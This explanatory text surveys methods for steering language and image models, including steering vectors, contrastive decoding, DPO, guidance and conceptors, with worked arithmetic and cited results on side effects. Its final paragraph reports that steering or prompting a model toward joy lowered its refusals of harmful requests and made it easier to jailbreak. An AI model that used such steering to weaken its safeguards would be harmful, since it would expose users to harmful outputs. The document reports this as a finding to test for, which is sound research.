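In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) introduced SteerScope, a suite of 15 measurements. Eleven cover side effects, including changes in fluency, relevance to the user's instruction, knowledge, maths, social bias and refusal. The researchers applied the suite to 23 methods on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Their main set contained 500 concepts, many of them topics or text patterns rather than character traits.

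Stronger steering generally produced more of the concept and more side effects. The next table shows two kinds of vector, each at the strength that gave it the best combined score for concept, relevance and fluency. GPT-4o-mini scored each quality from 0 to 2. Each cell gives the number for English instructions before the slash and the average for Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish after it.

| Vector | Model | Concept gained | Relevance lost | Fluency lost |
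|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged difference | 2B | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 |
| Averaged difference | 9B | 0.46 / 0.54 | 0.38 / 0.67 | 0.14 / 0.20 |
| Trained on preferences (RePS) | 2B | 0.92 / 0.89 | 0.48 / 0.82 | 0.17 / 0.43 |
| Trained on preferences (RePS) | 9B | 1.39 / 1.34 | 0.66 / 0.89 | 0.14 / 0.21 |

The losses are too large to be noise, because a control vector made by shuffling the example labels before averaging changed each English score by less than 0.04. The steering vectors worked about as well in other languages as in English, but they reduced relevance and fluency more. A developer who checked only whether the concept appeared would have missed this.

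Some loss of relevance is unavoidable in this task because the training examples insert a concept into answers to unrelated instructions. An answer about programming that also discusses apple trees will seem less relevant however well the vector works. Steering toward honesty or calmness might reduce relevance less.

The scores are also imprecise. Yang and colleagues rely on an earlier check of the same judging method, in which five people each rated 30 steered answers. The judge's scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.58, about the same as the 0.57 between one person and another. The scores are adequate for averages over hundreds of answers but not for judging a single one.

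Most of the vectors acted at layer 20 in both models. That is about 77% of the way through the smaller model but 48% of the way through the larger one, so the two models' results may differ because of the layer's relative depth as well as model size.

### Reversing the sign

Weak steering sometimes improved scores that it wasn't meant to affect. The concept itself might have helped the model, or any small disturbance might have helped a little. To find out which, Yang and colleagues ran the smaller model on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, adding vectors in some runs and subtracting them in others. Some of the gains from adding a vector disappeared or became losses when they subtracted it, which suggests that the vector's direction mattered.

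The arithmetic is simple if the change in the score has two parts: one that reverses with the sign of the strength, s, and one that grows with the square of the strength and is always harmful. Suppose the change, in percentage points, is

4s − 5s²

At a strength of 0.2, the score rises by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points. At −0.2, it falls by 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0 point. The average of the two changes is −0.2, which is the general damage. Half their difference is 0.8, which is the part that depends on direction. At a strength of 1, the general damage exceeds the benefit, and the score falls by 1 point.

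With so many methods and strengths tested, some small gains will occur by chance, so a gain that disappears is weak evidence. Chance is a less likely explanation when a gain becomes a clear loss. Yang and colleagues ran this test only on MMLU, in one small model and at one layer, so it is unknown whether fluency or refusal would show the same reversal.

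## What the methods assume and where they differ

The table compares the standard version of each method. The last column lists repairs that worked in at least some tests.

| Method | Where the contrast goes | Anchor | How the developer specifies the concept | Assumption about its direction | Limit on the away term | Typical artifact | Known repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative prompt | Denoising prediction, every step | Prediction for the negative prompt | A description | None, since each step recomputes it | None | Distorted pictures, or the unwanted thing itself | A push that fades with distance; a neutral anchor |
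| Strong and weak model | Logits, every token | None at first, later the strong model | Indirectly, by choosing the weak model | More of the same change is better | Plausibility rule | Obvious answers lose | Curves fitted to several model sizes |
| Two opposed prompts | Logits, every token | The away run, or none | Two descriptions | None, but the model must obey the away prompt | Plausibility rule in some versions | Suppressed refusals, longer replies | Optimized or neutral away prompt |
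| DPO | Weights | Reference model | Chosen and rejected responses | None | Steps shrink as the gap grows | Likelihood displacement | Removing overly similar pairs |
| Averaged steering vector | Activations | The prompt's own activation | Contrast pairs | One direction suits every prompt | None | Answer letters or length in the vector | Balanced pairs |
| Persona vector | Activations, in use or during training | The prompt's own activation | A trait's name and description | The same direction in every persona | None | Changed refusals | None established |
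| Vector trained on preferences | Activations | The prompt's own activation | Chosen and rejected responses | One direction suits every prompt | RePS removes only a positive component | Less relevant answers | Training that also protects ordinary text |

### Where the formulas agree

*On the Collapse of Generative Paths* (2025) writes the target distribution in both guidance and contrastive decoding as a product of several distributions, each raised to a power. A positive power steers the model toward a distribution, and a negative power steers it away. Guidance at strength γ raises the distribution for the described concept to the power γ and the neutral distribution to the power 1 − γ. Contrastive decoding raises the strong model's distribution to the power γ and the weak model's to −γ.

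The ideal DPO solution has the same form. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the best model for any reward as

reference probability × e^(reward ÷ β)

up to rescaling. If the reward is log(chosen probability ÷ rejected probability), this becomes the ratio formula with a strength of 1/β.

All three methods target a ratio of probabilities, but DPO compares whole responses, while contrastive decoding rescales after every token. A token can have a good ratio and still lead only to poor continuations, so the two methods could produce different text even with identical toward and away models.

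Like the inverted density, the product may not be a valid distribution in an image generator. Language models avoid this problem because their vocabulary is finite. Suppose a picture is a single number, the wanted pictures form a bell curve around 0 with variance 2, and the unwanted ones form a narrower curve around 0 with variance 1. At a strength of 3, the formula gives each picture a weight proportional to e^(x²/4), which grows without limit as x moves away from 0. In this example, the product is a valid distribution only if the strength is below 2. An empty prompt usually avoids the problem because it covers a broader range of pictures than the description does, but a negative prompt can easily be narrower than the ordinary prompt. The product also has to be valid at every noise level, not only for the finished picture.

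### Ratios and differences

Li, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MCLR*, found another way to describe guidance. They started from a fault in image generators: with the same starting noise and two different class labels, a model often produces pictures with much the same layout and only weak signs of either class. Their training objective raises the likelihood of pictures from the named class relative to pictures from other classes. When they fine-tune an existing model, the ideal result is

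existing probability + strength × (class probability − average over all classes)

with negative values set to zero. This is the general recipe again, but with differences between probabilities instead of ratios.

If a generator's "malamute" pictures are 80% true malamutes and 20% a blend of every class, a strength of 0.2 cancels the blend exactly. Real errors are surely messier, as Li, Jia and colleagues acknowledge.

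Subtracting probabilities boosts rare outcomes much less than the ratio formula does, because two tiny probabilities can have a huge ratio but only a tiny difference. At strength 3 in the landlord example, "kind" gets 0.50 + 3 × (0.70 − 0.20) = 2.0, and "zebra" gets 0.01 + 3 × (0.01 − 0.001) = 0.037. "Cruel" comes out negative and is set to zero. After rescaling, "zebra" has 1.8% of the probability, compared with 32% under the ratio formula, and its share stays below 1.9% at every strength.

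Li, Jia and colleagues prove that the prediction used in classifier-free guidance is the unique optimum of a version of their objective that weights each noisy picture differently. They also adapted DPO to the same task, treating pictures from the right class as chosen and pictures from another class as rejected, but their own objective improved pictures more in their tests. The ideal solution of the DPO version is the ratio. Guidance starts from the same contrast but doesn't sample from the ratio distribution, so it is not DPO carried out while the picture forms.

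### When a fixed vector does the same thing

A steering vector can also multiply probabilities by a ratio. In the simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, the network computes logits directly from the steered activation, with no layers or rescaling in between. Adding an averaged vector then multiplies each token's probability by

(typical toward probability ÷ typical away probability)^strength

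where "typical" means the geometric mean over the example texts. This is the formula for contrastive decoding, except that the ratio comes from the examples and never changes.

After "She paid by credit", a model predicts "card" whether its prompt is kind or cruel, so a contrast between the two prompts that is recomputed at each token almost vanishes. A fixed vector still pushes toward kind words there. The two methods agree only if the ratio of each token's probabilities under the two prompts is the same in every context. In a real model, the layers above the vector must also pass it on without distortion. Jafari and colleagues note that treating DPO as a fixed shift requires a linear approximation too.

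A weaker kind of agreement may be more realistic. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) consider the odds that the model will act on a concept rather than the probability of every word. They argue that adding a vector multiplies these odds by the same factor for every prompt. If the factor is 20, a behaviour's probability rises from 1% to 17%, or from 50% to 95%.

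Their derivation assumes that the concept lies along a single direction nearly at right angles to the directions for other concepts. It also assumes that the only possibilities are the concept and its complement, that the answer directly reflects which of the two the model favours, and that the steering strength is moderate.

To test this, they gave Llama 3.1 8B yes-or-no questions about five personas, such as a narcissist, with up to 128 examples of the persona's answers in the prompt. In their formula, examples and steering both add to the log of the odds:

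log-odds = starting value + effect of steering + effect of the examples

Additional examples have diminishing returns. The formula was fitted to some steering strengths and predicted the model's average behaviour at others with a correlation of 0.98. It also predicted how many examples the model would need to adopt the persona.

This has an unwelcome consequence for steering away from a behaviour. Suppose the log-odds start at −4 and N examples add half the square root of N. The persona takes over after 64 examples. Subtracting a vector worth 2 delays this to 144 examples but doesn't prevent it. (These numbers are invented, but the experiments showed the same kind of delay.)

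The agreement does not hold at high steering strengths. Steering usually worked at only one or a few layers, and for some models, such as Phi-4-mini, it had no clear effect. Bigelow and colleagues fitted averages over many questions, so individual answers may behave differently.

### Probability that leaks to other words

A vector that multiplies the right odds can still change probabilities that should stay the same. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, use the example of steering "He is my" from male to female. Ideally, the probability of "father" would move to "mother", and "friend" would keep its probability.

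Suppose a vector lowers the logit of "father", raises the logit of "mother" by the same amount, and leaves the logit of "friend" unchanged. The starting probabilities are made up.

| Change in logits | father | mother | friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.35 |

Halfway through, "friend" is the most likely word, although its logit has not changed, because "father" has lost probability faster than "mother" has gained it. This calculation doesn't depend on where the change in logits came from, so contrastive decoding can leak in the same way.

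Park and colleagues trace the problem to a confusion between measuring a concept and changing it. A probe's direction is used to read the concept from an activation. Steering by adding that direction to the activation relies on the assumption that it is also the right direction for changing the concept, which in general it isn't. Their alternative, dual steering, uses the average of all the token unembeddings, weighted by the tokens' current probabilities. It moves this average along the probe's direction and searches for an activation that produces the new average.

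Dual steering provably disturbs the rest of the output as little as possible, provided that the probe measures the concept correctly everywhere and that the words form neat pairs, such as "father" and "mother". When verbs were steered from "maintain" toward "maintains" in Gemma 3 4B, ordinary addition shifted some probability to unrelated words such as "to", while dual steering mostly moved it directly from one verb form to the other.

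Ordinary addition also works well when nearly all the probability is already on such pairs and the vector favours them over other words. Averaged differences often met this condition, so there is reason to prefer them to a probe's direction for simple addition. These results all concern the final layer, but most steering happens in the middle of the network.

### Opposite, absence and everything else

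The formulas don't specify what "away from X" should mean. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, showed how much this choice matters for sentiment. They built a vector from positive minus negative sentences and used it to steer Gemma 2 2B on prompts that called for positive or negative content. The table shows the share of wins, where a steered answer wins if it expresses the prompt's own sentiment more strongly than the unsteered answer does.

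| Steering | Positive prompts | Negative prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Positive − negative vector | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Negative − positive vector | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Conceptor | 0.76 | 0.48 |

The vector didn't make the model more emotional in general. It strengthened positive answers and suppressed negative ones, and reversing it did the opposite.

This is because sentiment has two poles. If positive text is at 1, neutral text at 0 and negative text at −1, the vector from negative to positive is 1 − (−1) = 2. Subtracting it from neutral text gives −2, so the text becomes very negative instead of just not positive. Talking like a pirate, by contrast, is either present (1) or absent (0). Subtracting a vector of length 1 turns pirate talk into ordinary talk. Subtracting it from ordinary talk gives −1, which doesn't correspond to any way of talking.

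A developer who wants neutral text can't get it from both poles with any fixed vector, since positive text has to move down and negative text has to move up. Multiplication can do both. A conceptor is a matrix that multiplies the activation along each direction by

energy ÷ (energy + threshold)

where the energy is the average squared value of the training examples along that direction. Squaring makes 1 and −1 count equally. With a threshold of 0.1, the factor for the sentiment direction is 1 ÷ 1.1, or 0.91. "Not sentiment" uses one minus this factor, 0.09, which brings positive and negative text almost to neutral.

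The conceptor itself keeps both poles, which explains its more balanced results. But a conceptor may also hold much besides the concept. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues found that their conceptors kept between 189 and 198 of 200 possible directions. Applying "not sentiment" could therefore also remove grammar or topics that the training sentences happened to share.

They tested negation only in combination with another concept. For example, they kept abortion as a topic and removed LGBTQ rights, then offered the model four answers. This modestly but clearly shifted the probabilities in the intended direction, raising that of the answer about abortion alone from 0.20 to 0.27 and lowering that of the answer about LGBTQ rights alone from 0.31 to 0.22.

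"Away" has other meanings in other methods. Simple negation in an image generator pushes the image towards whatever is least like the unwanted concept, while dynamic guidance allows anything that isn't that concept. Methods that use a weak model as the away term steer away from that model's faults. Taimeskhanov and colleagues mostly used text that their model wrote from an empty prompt, so their vectors pointed away from its ordinary writing. An instruction such as "steer away from anger" is incomplete unless it specifies whether the result should be calm, neutral or merely not angry.

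### Where the artifacts come from

Most of the failures have one of four causes:

- An away term without a limit. The inverted density filled an image generator's output with smears, and the same arithmetic made "zebra" a likely description of a landlord.
- A poor anchor. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes guidance as an unconditional direction plus a steering term, and a negative prompt replaces the unconditional direction too, which makes guidance collapse possible. DPO's reference model is also too weak an anchor to prevent likelihood displacement.
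- A pair that differs in more than the concept. Some vectors followed answer letters, and some trained models learned to say "Thank you". Training the vector doesn't remove the risk, since *YaPO* (2026) criticizes BiPO for mixing several concepts in one vector and trains on the features of a sparse autoencoder instead.
- A push where there is nothing to correct. Subtraction overshot in the two-dimensional example because the activation held little of the concept, and obvious blindness arises on questions that the strong model already answers correctly.

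These causes need different fixes. A plausibility rule limits the damage from an unlimited away term but doesn't fix a confounded pair. Even perfectly matched pairs produce a vector that steers the model on every prompt. Lowering the strength reduces most of these problems, but it also weakens the intended effect and doesn't prevent guidance collapse.

### Preference and utility

To compare methods fairly, we need to separate how much a method favours a concept from how much it damages the text. Xu and colleagues do this with two answers to the same prompt, one showing the concept and one showing its opposite:

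preference = log(probability with the concept ÷ probability with its opposite)

utility = log(total ÷ (1 − total))

The total is the combined probability of the two answers. Both answers are supposed to be sensible, so a fall in the total suggests that the model has become worse at the task. The two outcomes in the earlier DPO example show why both numbers are needed.

| Stage | With the concept | With its opposite | Preference | Utility |
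|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 10% | 0 | −1.4 |
| Chosen answer gains | 50% | 1% | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Both answers lose | 5% | 0.1% | 3.9 | −2.9 |

The last two rows have the same preference but different utility. Utility is a strict measure, though, because it falls even when probability moves to a third good answer.

Xu and colleagues measured preference and utility in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B while varying the strength of steering vectors, LoRA and direct changes to some of the models' weights. All three methods had similar effects. Preference rose linearly at low strengths, then levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength and fell in both directions before levelling off.

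Their explanation is that ordinary activations occupy a small region of activation space, and the later layers can interpret only activations near it. Activations stay close to this region after a small push but leave it after a large one. Curves based on this idea usually explained over 95% of the variation in the measurements. But each preference curve has nine adjustable numbers, so a good fit is to be expected and is only weak evidence that the explanation is right.

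The next table compares the methods on ten concepts from the benchmark that Wu and colleagues used for RePS. The scores combine concept, relevance and fluency on a scale from 0 to 2, with Gemma before the slash and Qwen after it. The unchanged models scored 0.50 and 0.47, and an averaged vector scored 1.06 and 1.00.

| Form of the change | Imitation | Preference training (RePS) | SPLIT |
|---|---|---|---|
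| Vector | 1.45 / 1.58 | 1.56 / 1.64 | 1.65 / 1.65 |
| LoRA | 1.52 / 1.32 | 1.65 / 1.40 | 1.64 / 1.64 |
| Some of the weights | 1.45 / 1.13 | 1.64 / 1.42 | 1.62 / 1.43 |

SPLIT, Xu and colleagues' own method, trains the model to imitate both the wanted and the unwanted answer, and adds a penalty whenever the wanted answer isn't ahead by a set margin. Imitating the unwanted answer protects utility because it is still a fluent answer to the question. SPLIT's gain over RePS is large in one case and small or slightly negative in the others.

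How the developer trains the change seems to matter at least as much as where the developer makes it. A trained vector did about as well as changes to the weights, and somewhat better on Qwen, while an untrained vector did much worse. Im and Li prove that the averaged difference, which is untrained, is the best single vector for moving unwanted activations onto the matching wanted ones, as measured by squared distance. In their tests it also beat two other untrained methods, one based on a classifier and one on the direction in which the differences vary most. But minimizing the distance between activations evidently doesn't produce the best text.

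### Prompts, training and vectors on the same tasks

*Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2025) compares prompting, fine-tuning, DPO and vectors on emotions and personality traits. The table shows some of its results for making Llama 3.1 8B express an emotion such as anger or joy. GPT-4o judged whether the model's free text expressed the right emotion and scored fluency and coherence from 1 to 5.

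| Method | Right emotion in free text | Right emotion in multiple choice | Fluency | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with instructions only | 77.5% | 100% | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Prompt with examples | 87.3% | 100% | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Vector at two middle layers, strength 3 | 50.3% | 85.7% | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Vector at two middle layers, strength 5 | 74.5% | 98.6% | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Vector at all layers | 92.4% | 33.8% | 2.4 | 1.7 |
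| Supervised fine-tuning | 73.5% | 46.7% | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| DPO | 57.8% | 34.0% | 4.5 | 3.8 |

Prompting did best overall. A vector could beat it on emotion in free text only at a strength that ruined the writing, another example of the trade-off between preference and utility. Three other models showed the same pattern.

DPO's poor result should be interpreted with some caution. It comes from a different data set than the supervised fine-tuning result, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the rejected responses. More training also changed DPO's results unpredictably.

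Vectors were clearly better than prompts at controlling intensity. Changing "slightly" to "intensely" in a prompt had little effect on how much emotion the output expressed, while raising a vector's strength increased it steadily. Vectors also did well on personality. For extraversion, a vector at a few layers matched or beat the best prompt on answers to everyday situations and on writing style. Fine-tuning and DPO did well on a personality questionnaire but poorly on those two tests, so a developer who relied on the questionnaire would have chosen the wrong method.

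Some side effects occurred whether steering or prompting produced the emotion. Steering Llama toward joy made it refuse fewer harmful requests and made it easier to jailbreak, and so did prompting it for joy. Anger made the model's language more toxic but made it slightly better at protecting private information. Using a prompt instead of a vector would avoid the damage to fluency, but the developer would still have to test the safety of a model prompted for joy.
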